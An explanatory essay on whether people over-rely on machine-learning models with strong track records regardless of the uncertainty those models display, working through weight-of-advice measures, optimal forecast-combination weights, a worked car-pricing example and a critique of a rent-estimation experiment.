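# Overreliance on a machine-learning model believed to be excellent, whatever uncertainty it shows

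## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Overreliance on a machine-learning model means following the model's predictions more than the available information justifies. Psychologists and computer scientists study it in settings where a person makes a decision with a model's advice, such as a doctor using a risk estimate or a bank clerk using a credit score. One suspected cause is the model's good reputation. People who know that a model has performed very well may follow it even when its output shows that a particular prediction is uncertain.

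Alice wants to sell her car. A pricing model with a very good record predicts $20,000, but it puts nearly all its probability on prices close to $17,000 or $23,000 and hardly any on prices in between. (Perhaps the listing doesn't say whether the car was ever in a collision, which would change the price by $6,000.) *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) uses this example, without the model's good record, to ask whether Alice should advertise at the model's price or rely on what she knows herself.

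The $20,000 is a *point prediction*, the single value that the model outputs for a case. Often it is the mean of the *predictive distribution*, the model's probabilities for all possible outcomes of that case. A distribution can be narrow, with most of the probability on a few prices, or wide, with the probability spread over many. Its shape can also vary. Alice's has two peaks, while others are skewed, with a long tail on one side. In the 2020 version of their paper, for example, McGrath and colleagues also imagine a car that will not sell for less than $18,000 but might sell for as much as $30,000.

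Two distributions can have the same width but different shapes. Suppose Alice's two peaks are equally likely bell curves, each with a standard deviation (the usual measure of width) of $500. The mean is exactly $20,000, and the chance that the car sells within $1,000 of it is about 1 in 30,000. With a single bell curve that had the same mean and the same overall standard deviation, roughly $3,040, the chance would be 26%.

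Many interfaces do not show the whole curve. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) describe the common summaries in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. A numerical prediction is usually summarized with an interval, such as the mean with error bars. Alice would see "$20,000, plus or minus $3,000", but not the two peaks. For a prediction that sorts cases into categories, such as whether a patient has diabetes, the summary is a *confidence score*, the model's estimate of the probability that this prediction is correct. *Case-level uncertainty* means how uncertain the model's prediction is for the case at hand, whether the interface shows a distribution, an interval or a score.

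The displays help only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. If the pricing model is calibrated, then among the many cars for which it shows two equal peaks, about half sell near the lower price and half near the upper one. Calibration differs from accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that returns the overall spread of outcomes for every input, which is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell one case from another. More important for Alice, a model can have small errors on average and still attach badly wrong probabilities to individual predictions, so hearing that it is accurate doesn't help her much in deciding whether to believe the two peaks.

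That news is the model's *track record*, meaning what a user knows of its performance over many past cases. A track record describes average performance, whereas a predictive distribution concerns one case, so a model with a good record can still be very uncertain about a particular case. Suppose the model has priced 1,000 cars, missing the sale price by about $400 on 950 of them and by about $3,000 on the other 50. Its average error is $530, under 3% of the price of a $20,000 car. But two peaks, each $3,000 away from the prediction, would mark Alice's car as one of the 50, for which the error to expect is about $3,000 rather than $530.

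Users can learn about a model's record by being told or by watching. *Stated accuracy* is a figure that someone gives them, usually from test data that the developers held back from training. *Observed accuracy* is what they see for themselves while working with the model. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, examined how each affects laypeople's trust. The two can differ, and observed accuracy over a handful of cases is noisy. A model that is right 80% of the time will get ten out of ten about one time in nine. A belief that a model is excellent can therefore be wrong, regardless of how people act on it.

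### The conjecture

The claim appears near the end of the 2023 text, where McGrath and colleagues list model performance among the factors that future studies might examine. They suggest that decision makers who know a model performs excellently "may heavily rely on the model regardless of their expertise" and regardless of the shape or variance of the predictive distribution. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it stands for width here.) The claim is a single sentence, offered as an example, and does not appear in the 2020 version.

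McGrath and colleagues' experiment, in which 190 people estimated apartment rents with a model's help, did not vary the model's performance. Every participant saw the same three practice apartments, on which the model missed the true rent by $84, $40 and $510, and received no feedback on the seven that followed. Few people would call that record excellent, and the researchers chose the practice results partly so that participants would have no incentive to agree with the model blindly. The sentence about excellent performance is therefore a hypothesis that the rent study does not support.

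It is also loosely worded, which is fair enough for a remark about future work. "Excellent" comes without a threshold and "heavily" without an amount. "Regardless" could mean that the distribution makes no difference at all, or only that it makes less difference than it otherwise would. The strict reading is probably too strict to be interesting, because any small effect of width would refute it. On the looser reading the claim breaks into three statements that an experiment could test separately:

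- A strong track record raises reliance.
- The width and shape of the predictive distribution have little effect on reliance.
- A strong track record weakens whatever effect width and shape have.

Common sense and research on advice in general both suggest that people rely more on a model with a good record. Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when descriptions suggested a poor adviser, 37% when they were neutral and 48% when they suggested a good one. A description is weaker evidence of quality than a record of performance, so records probably affect reliance too.

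If width and shape have little effect, that may be how people treat uncertainty in general, and it could also hold for a model with a mediocre record or none. The conjecture is distinctive only in claiming that a strong record weakens their effect. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of another. The remark about expertise has the same form. If specialists and laypeople respond differently to a distribution, a strong record should shrink the difference.

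The idea that a model's record weakens people's response to uncertainty is in some tension with their general neglect of it. If people ignore the width and shape of a distribution from the start, the record has no response to weaken. An experiment would then find heavy reliance under every distribution, as the claim predicts, even though the record had not caused the indifference. A fair test therefore needs a display that people respond to when they know nothing special about the model.

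### How researchers measure reliance

*Reliance* is how far a user's final decision follows the model's prediction. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. In the standard procedure, participants give two estimates. For example, Alice looks at a car's details and writes down a price, then sees the model's prediction, with or without its distribution, and gives a final price. Researchers call this a judge–advisor system, with Alice as the judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found a sequential procedure like this in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed.

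The two estimates yield a measure called *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the user's first estimate to the model's prediction that the user moves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, write it as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. If Alice starts at $16,000, sees $20,000 and revises to $19,000, she has moved $3,000 out of a possible $4,000, and her weight of advice is 0.75. Full adoption of the prediction gives 1, splitting the difference gives 0.5, and staying put gives 0.

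A simpler measure is the distance between the revised estimate and the model's prediction, which McGrath and colleagues call the final disagreement. For Alice it is $1,000. It is also $1,000 for a seller who started at $19,000 and never changed that estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they collected a first estimate because final disagreement cannot distinguish people whom the model persuaded from people who agreed with it anyway.

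Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out of their average. Because the formula uses absolute values, a move away from the prediction counts as much as an equal move towards it. A worse problem arises when the distribution has two peaks, because the formula measures movement towards the point prediction, which is then a poor measure of how much someone used the model. Suppose Alice starts at $16,000, studies the distribution, decides that her car belongs with the lower peak and revises to $17,000. Her weight of advice is 0.25, which suggests light reliance, even though she used everything the model gave her.

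The model can also influence the first estimate, which people make before seeing its prediction. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for both estimates on one apartment before moving to the next. People who could see how a simple model worked began to make first estimates close to its predictions, apparently because they had learned its pricing rule. The main experiment therefore collected all twelve first estimates before introducing the model. The same problem can arise in studies of observed accuracy, because participants have to watch the model at work and may learn to price apartments as they watch. This learning would reduce their disagreement with the model even if they did not defer to it.

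When answers are categories, there is no distance between them to measure, so researchers gauge reliance by counting decisions. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the model's, and the switch fraction is the share of cases in which users change their decision after seeing the advice.

The invented weights of advice below illustrate the difference between a record that raises reliance and a record that weakens the effect of width.

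| | Narrow distribution | Wide distribution | Effect of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Excellent record, no weakening | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Excellent record, with weakening | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the record adds 0.30 to reliance, three times what a narrow distribution adds, yet people respond to width exactly as before. Only the bottom row fits the conjecture. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports that stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than the model's confidence on people's willingness to follow it. By itself, a larger effect of accuracy is compatible with both the middle and bottom rows. Also, someone who already adopts the prediction in full cannot move any closer to it, so a record strong enough to push everyone near a weight of 1 will shrink the effect of width, whatever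 people think of the distribution.

### Heavy reliance and overreliance

None of these measures shows by itself that anyone has made a mistake. A sensible person's weight of advice would be 1 when the model is much more accurate than she is. Identifying overreliance requires a standard for how much reliance the situation called for.

Many studies judge reliance by whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They add that a user who follows a highly accurate system in every case may score well without relying on it appropriately, because she is merely complying. She has not shown *discrimination*, the ability to rely more on the predictions that deserve it and less on those that do not. Bhatt and colleagues, writing about uncertainty, say that treating all predictions alike can lead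 people to rely too much on spurious outputs and too little on accurate ones.

Scoring by outcome works tolerably well over a batch of cases with known answers, but it is too harsh for single decisions. Someone who accepts predictions with a calibrated confidence score of 90% will be wrong one time in ten, and may still have been right to accept the prediction that failed. The conjecture concerns uncertainty that the user can see before the outcome is known, so it is better to ask, as the opening definition does, whether she followed the model further than the information she had justified.

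By that standard, Alice may or may not be overrelying on the model. If she knows little about cars and her guesses tend to miss by $5,000, advertising at $20,000 improves on her own judgment, because that price will miss by about $3,000 whichever peak is right. A dealer who usually comes within $1,000 would do worse by deferring to the model. And if Alice knows about the collision that the listing left out, she can choose the $17,000 peak, and the model's good record on other cars is no reason to ask $20,000.

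## How much a user should rely on an uncertain prediction

How much Alice should rely on the pricing model depends on how far off her own estimates tend to be and how far off the model is likely to be on her car. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much to rely on a numerical estimate from these two quantities when the goal is to minimize average squared error.

### The best weight on the model

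Suppose that a user's estimates and the model's predictions are both unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average. Her errors have standard deviation $h$, the model's errors have standard deviation $m$ (a letter that stood for the prediction itself in the formula for weight of advice), and the correlation between them is $r$. She moves a share $w$ of the way from her estimate to the prediction. Her final error is then $(1-w)$ times her own error plus $w$ times the model's, and its variance is

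$$V(w) = (1-w)^2h^2 + w^2m^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,h\,m$$

The variance is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where

$$-2(1-w)h^2 + 2wm^2 + 2(1-2w)\,r\,h\,m = 0$$

and solving for $w$ gives the best weight:

$$w = \frac{h^2 - r\,h\,m}{h^2 + m^2 - 2\,r\,h\,m}$$

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces this rule to Bates and Granger, who worked it out in 1969 for pairs of forecasts. When the errors are uncorrelated, the weight on the model reduces to $h^2/(h^2+m^2)$. A user who is as accurate as the model should move halfway to its prediction, and one whose errors are twice as large as the model's should move 80% of the way. With uncorrelated errors, full deference, a weight of 1, is best only if the model makes no errors, because even a poor independent estimate contains some information.

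### A good average with some bad cases

A hypothetical user estimates rents with errors that have a standard deviation of $200 and are unrelated to the model's. The model's errors have a standard deviation of $80 in 80% of cases and $250 in the other 20%, and the display shows the correct standard deviation each time. (McGrath and colleagues used these two values for the narrow and wide bell curves in their rent study.) The user's best weight on the model's prediction is 0.86 in the narrow cases and 0.39 in the wide ones.

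The table compares that policy with some simpler ones. The figures are root-mean-square errors, the square root of the average squared error.

| | Narrow cases (80%) | Wide cases (20%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate only | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Full deference | $80 | $250 | $133 |
| Weight of 0.69 in every case | $83 | $184 | $111 |
| Full deference if narrow, halfway if wide | $80 | $160 | $101 |
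| Best weight in each case | $74 | $156 | $96 |

In the narrow cases, deferring fully to the model gives her an error of $80, close to the $74 she could achieve at best. In the wide cases it gives $250 against $156, and she would do better to ignore the model altogether. Her overall error still falls from $200 without the model to $133 with it, so if she looks only at her average results, she will conclude, correctly, that following the model has helped her. The wide cases make up a fifth of all cases but account for about 92% of the squared error she could have avoided.

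The weight of 0.69 is the best she could choose if she knew the model's record but saw no widths. So in this example, the record alone does not justify deferring fully to the model. If she also sees the widths and uses them well, her error falls from $111 to $96.

She can get most of that benefit without the formula. Following the model when the curve is narrow and going halfway when it is wide brings her to $101. This matters because nobody knows their own error, the model's error and the correlation exactly. Forecasters who estimate the weights from past data have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that a plain average often beats estimated weights, although the weights should do better given enough data. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) attributes this to noise in the weights, which increases the variance of the combined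 forecast by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The best weight is therefore more useful as a standard for judging reliance than as a procedure for users to follow.

If the stated uncertainty for a case is correct, the model's average error should not affect how much the user relies on that prediction. For this user, the best weight on a prediction with a standard deviation of $250 is 0.39, whether the model's average error is $80 or $800. The conjecture therefore describes a mistake when people have good reason to believe the stated uncertainty but still rely more on the prediction because the model has a strong record.

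### Novices, specialists and shared errors

If the user's errors are $600 instead of $200, her best weight on the model's prediction is 0.98 in the narrow cases and 0.85 in the wide ones. She loses little by deferring fully even in the wide cases, where her error is $250 instead of the $231 she would get with the best weight.

So a novice should hardly respond to width. Her weight should change by 0.13 between the narrow and wide cases, compared with 0.47 for the more skilled user. If novices in an experiment follow wide predictions nearly as closely as narrow ones, they may be behaving sensibly. The part of the conjecture about expertise is more worrying, because specialists have the most to lose if they behave like novices because of a model's reputation.

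Correlated errors change the best weights, sometimes a lot. A user's and a model's estimates may both leave out the same thing, such as a nightclub below the apartment, and a user who has learned the model's pricing rule, as people did in the pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, will tend to repeat its mistakes. With a correlation of 0.4, the more skilled user's best weight on the model rises to exactly 1 in the narrow cases, because her own estimate no longer adds anything, and drops to 0.32 in the wide cases. Shared errors can therefore make it right to defer fully to the model on narrow predictions, but a bigger mistake to do so on wide ones.

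An appendix to *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that combining any two unbiased forecasts helps only if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For the skilled user's wide cases, that ratio is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, the model's prediction should get no weight, and above 0.8 the formula gives it a negative weight, which would mean moving away from the prediction. Few people could know the correlation well enough to act on this. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination* notes that the estimated weight becomes very unstable when two forecasters' errors are highly correlated, and that keeping it between 0 and 1 adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance.

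### When the distribution has two peaks

The formula doesn't account for the shape of the prediction's curve. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) explains that, under squared error, the optimal weights depend only on the average errors, their variances and the correlations between them. But this holds for someone who can only choose how far to move between two numbers, and Alice can do better because she can see the whole curve.

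Take her two equally likely peaks again, at $17,000 and $23,000, each with a spread of $500. Suppose that her own estimate is $21,500 and that her errors are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of $2,000, and unrelated to the model's. She can combine the two sources as follows:

- **Compare the peaks.** Her estimate is $1,500 below the upper peak and $4,500 above the lower one. Allowing for her own error and the spread of each peak, an estimate of $21,500 is 8.3 times as likely if the car belongs with the upper peak. The model's even odds become about 89% for the upper peak.
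- **Adjust within each peak.** The peaks are much narrower than her own error, so her estimate barely moves them. The upper one shifts to about $22,910 and the lower one to about $17,260.
- **Average the two,** weighting each by its new probability. The result is about $22,300.

This best estimate lies outside the range between her own $21,500 and the marked point prediction of $20,000. She has learned from the model that cars like hers seldom sell for $21,500, and has used her own judgment to decide which way to move. She moves $800 away from the point prediction. Because weight of advice ignores direction, hers is 0.54, as if she had moved about halfway towards the prediction. Her final disagreement, however, grows from $1,500 to $2,300, as if she had rejected the advice.

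The weighting formula does badly here too. Using the whole distribution's standard deviation of about $3,040, it gives a weight of 0.30 and a price of $21,050, which isn't close to either peak. Given what Alice now believes, that price has a root-mean-square error of about $2,210, compared with $1,990 for keeping her first estimate, $1,810 for the full calculation and $2,930 for deferring to the marked price. The formula gives the fixed share to move that works best on average over many cars, but for this car its error is larger than if Alice kept her first estimate.

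Her advantage is information the model lacks, perhaps about a collision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the crucial distinction. If a user knows nothing beyond what the model already uses, she can take calibrated probabilities at face value, and automation should give the best decisions. The same isn't true of a user with private information, because calibration holds only relative to the information the model had. Half of all cars with a listing like Alice's may indeed sell near $17,000, but the share could be far lower among cars whose owners know there was no collision. Following the model's probabilities over her own knowledge can then make her decision worse, even though the model is calibrated.

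### What counts as a good answer

So far a good answer has meant one with a small squared error. Under other definitions the best answer can be quite different, especially for distributions with unusual shapes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which value to report under each *loss function*, the rule that assigns a penalty to every possible error. The mean is best under squared error and the median under absolute error. If all that matters is being within some tolerance of the true value, the best answer is the midpoint of the interval, twice the tolerance wide, that holds the most probability.

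If a seller with no opinion of her own sees Alice's two peaks, her best answer under squared error is the marked $20,000. Under absolute error, any price between about $18,500 and $21,500 is about equally good, because moving a dollar closer to one peak moves her a dollar further from the other. But if she needs to be within $1,000 of the sale price, $20,000 is close to the worst choice because it almost never succeeds, while $17,000 and $23,000 each succeed 48% of the time.

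Errors in one direction can also be worse than errors in the other. If each dollar of underpricing is three times as bad as a dollar of overpricing, the best answer here is $23,000, the figure that the car's price has a 75% chance of falling below. Wang and colleagues cite work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights for combining forecasts depend strongly on this kind of asymmetry and on skew in the errors.

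Alice, who has her own opinion, should answer $22,300 under squared error, about $22,840 under absolute error, and about $22,910 if she has to be within $1,000. The last answer succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 71% for $22,300. Her information brings the three answers closer together, and all of them are well above $20,000.

A skewed distribution raises the same issue in a milder form. If a car cannot sell for less than $18,000 and the probability falls off exponentially above that price, with a mean of $20,000, the median is about $19,390. For a seller who needs a prediction within $1,000 of the sale price, the best answer is $19,000, which is close enough 63% of the time, compared with 38% for the mean.

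McGrath and colleagues marked the mean on every curve as the model's prediction and measured how closely people agreed with it. But a participant who wants to be roughly right as often as possible should guess away from the mean when the curve has two peaks, and somewhat below it when the curve has a long upper tail. Gneiting complains that people who ask for a "best prediction" often don't define "best", so forecasters may report different features of the same distribution. Unless participants know how an error will be scored, the distance between their guesses and the mean can't show whether they relied on the model too much.

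### What a track record vouches for

All the calculations above assume that the stated widths are right, but a record of accurate point predictions does not establish this. Suppose that the rent model's root-mean-square error over many past apartments is $133, and that it has displayed a width of $80 in 80% of cases and $250 in the rest. A calibrated model would produce that record, but so would a model whose errors had a standard deviation of $133 in every case, whatever width it displayed.

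The user whose own errors are $200 should use weights of 0.86 and 0.39 if the widths are calibrated. If they are meaningless, she should use 0.69 throughout, because responding to the widths would raise her error from $111 to $121. Discounting the stated uncertainty can therefore be reasonable. But full deference gives an error of $133 in either case, so doubting the widths is not a reason to defer fully.

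In practice she may be unsure which model she has. If she thinks both equally likely, her best weights are 0.77 for narrow predictions and 0.50 for wide ones. She relies on the wide predictions more than she would if she trusted the display completely, and the gap between the two weights shrinks from 0.47 to 0.27. This is partly because she falls back on the model's record, the $133, when she doubts the display. An observer would see a good record weaken the effect of width, as the conjecture predicts, even though she was making no mistake. An experiment can therefore show that people err in this way only if it gives them good reason to believe the widths.

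Anyone who has kept the data can provide such grounds by reporting errors separately for narrow and wide predictions, instead of as one average. Over 20 past wide cases, a calibrated model would have a root-mean-square error of roughly $250 and the model with meaningless widths roughly $133, a gap too large to put down to chance. Bhatt and colleagues stress that the predictive distribution has to match the true distribution of outcomes, so it isn't enough for errors to be larger where the curves are wider. If the displayed widths were $80 and $250 but the real errors were $120 and $180, the display would rank the cases correctly but exaggerate the contrast, and the best weights would be 0.74 and 0.55.

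For models that sort cases into categories, a developer can report a calibration error, which measures the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Hullman and colleagues explain that a common version, the expected calibration error, puts an upper limit on how much a user can lose by trusting the stated probabilities in any decision with bounded payoffs. The limit is loose, but users need to know how much they could lose this way, and an accuracy figure does not show it.

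The rent study gave participants little reason to trust the curves. McGrath and colleagues drew them by hand instead of deriving them from the model, so that every participant would see the intended shape and width. The model also missed by $510 during practice, which was more than six times the standard deviation of the narrow curves. A participant who noticed this would have been right to suspect that those curves were too narrow.

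Even for point predictions, a good record can mean less than it seems to. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters over 100,000 days. One knew how the price was generated and always predicted its true mean. The other predicted 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because most prices were small and the mean is not the best forecast under that measure. The informed forecaster had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. A user who hears that a model has an excellent record should ask which error measure was used.

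### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

People can lose accuracy by always deferring to a model, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of overreliance, accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, confuses these two errors and leads to contradictions. When people with a model do worse than the model alone, they should apparently have relied on it more. Yet researchers who examine such results often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which the researchers count as overreliance.

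In the framework, the user has her own answer, sees the model's and must choose between them. Her *reliance level* is how often she takes the model's answer when the two differ. The analysis compares her performance with that of an ideal user who understands the available information perfectly:

- The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always taking the model's answer or always keeping one's own.
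- The *benchmark* is the performance of the ideal user, who chooses case by case.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is what the ideal user would achieve if she had to take the model's answer exactly as often as the real user did, but could pick the cases in which it helps most.

The *reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, which is the performance lost by following the model too often or too seldom overall. The *discrimination loss* is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the real user's performance, which is the performance lost by following the model in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, so a total loss of 1 means that the user did no better than the best fixed policy.

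The rent example fits this scheme if the loss is squared error. Always taking the model's answer is the best fixed policy. The ideal user takes it in the narrow cases and keeps her own estimate in the wide ones, so her reliance level is 80%. The table shows the losses for users who ignore width and take the model's answer in a random 80%, 90% or 100% of cases.

| Reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Total |
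|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In its most extreme form, the conjecture implies that people always defer to the model. They would have a reliance loss but no discrimination loss, because they would no longer be choosing which cases to defer on. In a milder form, people would follow a celebrated model most of the time without regard to its uncertainty, and would have both kinds of loss.

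Total losses fall as reliance rises. Users who ignore width do better if a model's reputation persuades them to defer every time, because their occasional refusals were random and mostly hurt them. A strong record does harm when it affects someone who would otherwise have used the widths well. Such a user starts by relying on the model in 80% of cases, all of them the right ones, with no loss of either kind, and ends with a loss of 1. Whether the conjecture describes a real danger therefore depends mainly on its third statement, that a record weakens people's response to uncertainty, and on whether that response was useful.

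Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and found that the balance between reliance loss and discrimination loss varied. In one by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law-school admission questions with a model about as accurate as they were. They took its answers more often than the ideal user would have, but lost very little by doing so. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained only slightly by choosing when to follow it. Participants who were told the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those shown a heatmap explanation, and a similar reliance loss. This is odd, because an overall accuracy figure cannot show which reviews are doubtful. The result does not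 support the idea that knowing a model's record makes people less discriminating.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the model's prediction from the start. Reliance studies usually collect this first prediction, so they may make people's overall reliance look better than it would be in a workplace where people see the model's prediction from the start.

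The framework lets a user adopt either their own answer or the model's, but nothing in between, which is a limitation for predictions of rents and car prices. Guo and colleagues leave numerical predictions to future work. In the rent example, their ideal user has a root-mean-square error of about $115, while someone who always moves 69% of the way to the model's prediction, without looking at the widths, has an error of $111.

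## What people do when shown wide, skewed and two-peaked predictions

McGrath and colleagues tested something close to the conjecture's claim that the width and shape of a distribution have little effect on reliance. In their rent study, people agreed with the model more when they saw a distribution, but its type made no clear difference. Researchers who varied uncertainty in other ways got different results.

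### The rent experiment

McGrath and colleagues recruited 190 people in two rounds. The 95 who took part in 2020 were mainly students and researchers from several universities. The other 95 joined in 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All estimated the monthly rents of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from their floor area, number of bedrooms and relative size. The researchers had fitted the model, a linear regression, to 75 rental listings.

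Everyone started with a tutorial page on how to read a predictive distribution, with an example of each type. After the three practice apartments, each participant gave a first and a revised estimate for seven more, which made 1,330 responses in all. Each participant saw one of five displays, chosen at random, for all seven apartments.

| Display | Standard deviation | Participants | With a strong machine-learning background |
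|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction only | none shown | 40 | 15 |
| Narrow bell curve | $80 | 37 | 9 |
| Wide bell curve | $250 | 36 | 9 |
| Skewed curve | $250 | 38 | 11 |
| Two-peaked curve | $250 | 39 | 8 |

Besides final disagreement, the researchers measured initial disagreement (the distance from a person's first estimate to the model's prediction) and the update (the distance from the person's first estimate to their second).

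Participants who saw a distribution ended an average of $49 closer to the model's prediction than those who saw only the point prediction (p = 0.0042). The group shown a narrow bell curve ended closest. Even people shown two peaks, with hardly any probability near the marked prediction, ended closer to it than people who saw no distribution.

The differences among all five groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.069), and the updates did not differ significantly (p = 0.20). This slightly weakens the $49 result, because the groups may have started at different distances from the model's predictions, although their starting points did not differ significantly either (p = 0.28).

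The 69 participants who knew the area from having lived in or near Cambridge made first estimates closer to the model's predictions and then changed them less. Their final estimates differed from the predictions by about as much as everyone else's (p = 0.35).

### How large an effect of width the study could have missed

McGrath and colleagues do not report a test comparing only the four distributions, but its result can be calculated from the two tests they do report. Nearly all the variation among the five groups is between people who saw a distribution and people who did not. Among the four distributions, the F statistic is about 0.19 (p ≈ 0.90), whereas chance alone would give a value around 1. The marginal result for the five groups therefore does not support the idea that width or shape mattered.

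This does not show that people ignored the width, though. The $49 difference and its p-value imply that participants' average final disagreements had a standard deviation of about $95. With 37 people in one bell-curve group and 36 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about $44 either way. The observed difference was at most $17, so the true effect of width could be zero or as much as $60, more than the effect of showing a distribution at all.

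Participants who believed the curves and used them well should have responded to the curves' width by more than $60. The user from the previous section, whose own errors have a standard deviation of $200, might start $300 from the prediction. She should then end about $41 away when the curve is narrow and $183 away when it is wide, a difference of $142. For the novice, whose errors have a standard deviation of $600 and who starts $600 away, the difference should be about $78. If participants were anything like these two and had good reason to trust the curves, they responded to width less than they should have.

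Among the 52 participants with a strong machine-learning background, the type of display affected both final disagreement (p = 0.011) and the update (p = 0.025). They updated most when they saw the narrow bell curve, and about as much with the wide, skewed and two-peaked curves as with no distribution. McGrath and colleagues suggest that people with less experience may pay less attention to variance.

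This evidence is weak. The five groups of specialists had 8 to 15 people each. With two kinds of expertise and three measures, the researchers could make a dozen such comparisons, and the smallest of a dozen p-values is weaker evidence than the same value from a single planned test. They also don't report a direct test of whether specialists responded differently from everyone else.

It is also unclear whether training in machine learning was the reason. In the 2020 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues counted 49 people with this training among the 95 recruited from universities, so only three of the 95 Prolific participants can have had it. The specialists therefore differed from most of the others in how the researchers recruited them, and probably in many other ways. Of the 69 people who had lived around Cambridge, 67 also came from the university group.

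Any effect the type of display had on the university participants in the first round was probably weaker, or had a different pattern, among the Prolific participants in the second. The test of the five groups gave p = 0.0715 with only the university participants, almost the same as for all 190. If the Prolific participants had shown the same differences, doubling the sample would have brought the p-value well below 0.01.

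### What the design does to the result

Each participant saw only one type of distribution. Someone who sees a standard deviation of $250 on every apartment has only the tutorial examples to compare it with when judging whether that is a lot for a rent. The width never changes, so it can't help her decide which of the seven predictions to follow. The conjecture is about a model that is usually confident but is unsure about the case at hand, and no participant in the rent study saw such a model.

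McGrath and colleagues chose this design because seeing one type of distribution might change how people respond to the next. That is a real risk, and people who see both wide and narrow curves may also guess what the researchers want to know. But the design makes an effect of width harder to detect, because differences between people add noise. Comparing the same person's responses to narrow and wide curves would remove much of that noise.

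The researchers drew the curves by hand, so they could keep every point prediction the same in all five groups and change only the curve. Differences in the point predictions therefore can't explain differences between the groups. But the widths of the curves were unrelated to the model's real errors, so there is no way to tell how closely participants should have followed the wide predictions. The study therefore measures how much participants relied on the model, but not whether they relied on it too much.

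The interface also printed the marked mean in bold, so participants could use that number without reading the curve. This probably made the four distribution groups differ less than if participants had needed to read a price off the curve. Many real systems also show a headline number, so the result may still be a fair guide to how people use them.

The practice round affects the comparison between seeing a distribution and seeing none. The model's three practice errors had a root-mean-square size of about $300, nearly all of it due to the $510 miss, so a curve with a standard deviation of $250 suggests the model is slightly more accurate than it was in practice. The user whose own errors are $200 should give the model a weight of 0.31 if she goes by the practice errors and 0.39 if she believes the wide curve. She should agree with the model more when she sees even the wide curve than when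 she sees none, and people did. So the $49 result doesn't show that people disregarded the uncertainty they were shown.

The $510 miss cast doubt on the narrow curve but was only about twice the standard deviation of the wide one. Participants who distrusted the narrow curve would have behaved more like those shown the wide curve, which could have hidden a response to width that people would show with a credible display.

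Participants earned $3, and in each round the three with the best scores won another $30. They knew that the score was the average distance of their two estimates from the true rents. The apartments were hypothetical, however, and the researchers used the model's predictions as the true rents. Participants didn't know this, so it can't have tempted them to copy the model. But the bonuses went to the people who agreed with the model most, so winning one isn't evidence of accuracy.

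The scoring rule participants heard matters more for the two-peaked curve. When the score depends on average distance, a participant with no view of her own does no worse by moving to the marked mean, as with Alice's car, so agreeing with it doesn't show that she misunderstood the curve.

### When each person sees both certain and uncertain predictions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, let the uncertainty vary from case to case. Participants predicted the percentile rank of graduate school applicants from test scores, grades and a few other facts. In each case they either adopted a regression model's prediction or gave their own. They earned a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy.

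The experiment used six applicants. The model's uncertainty was low for three of them and high for the other three. Each participant judged all six with five displays. Two showed only the applicant's data. The other three showed the model's prediction alone, the prediction with a violin plot (a probability curve mirrored about its axis), or the prediction with a row of question marks, where more golden marks meant more uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment with 50 people and repeated it with 27 others and a new set of applicants.

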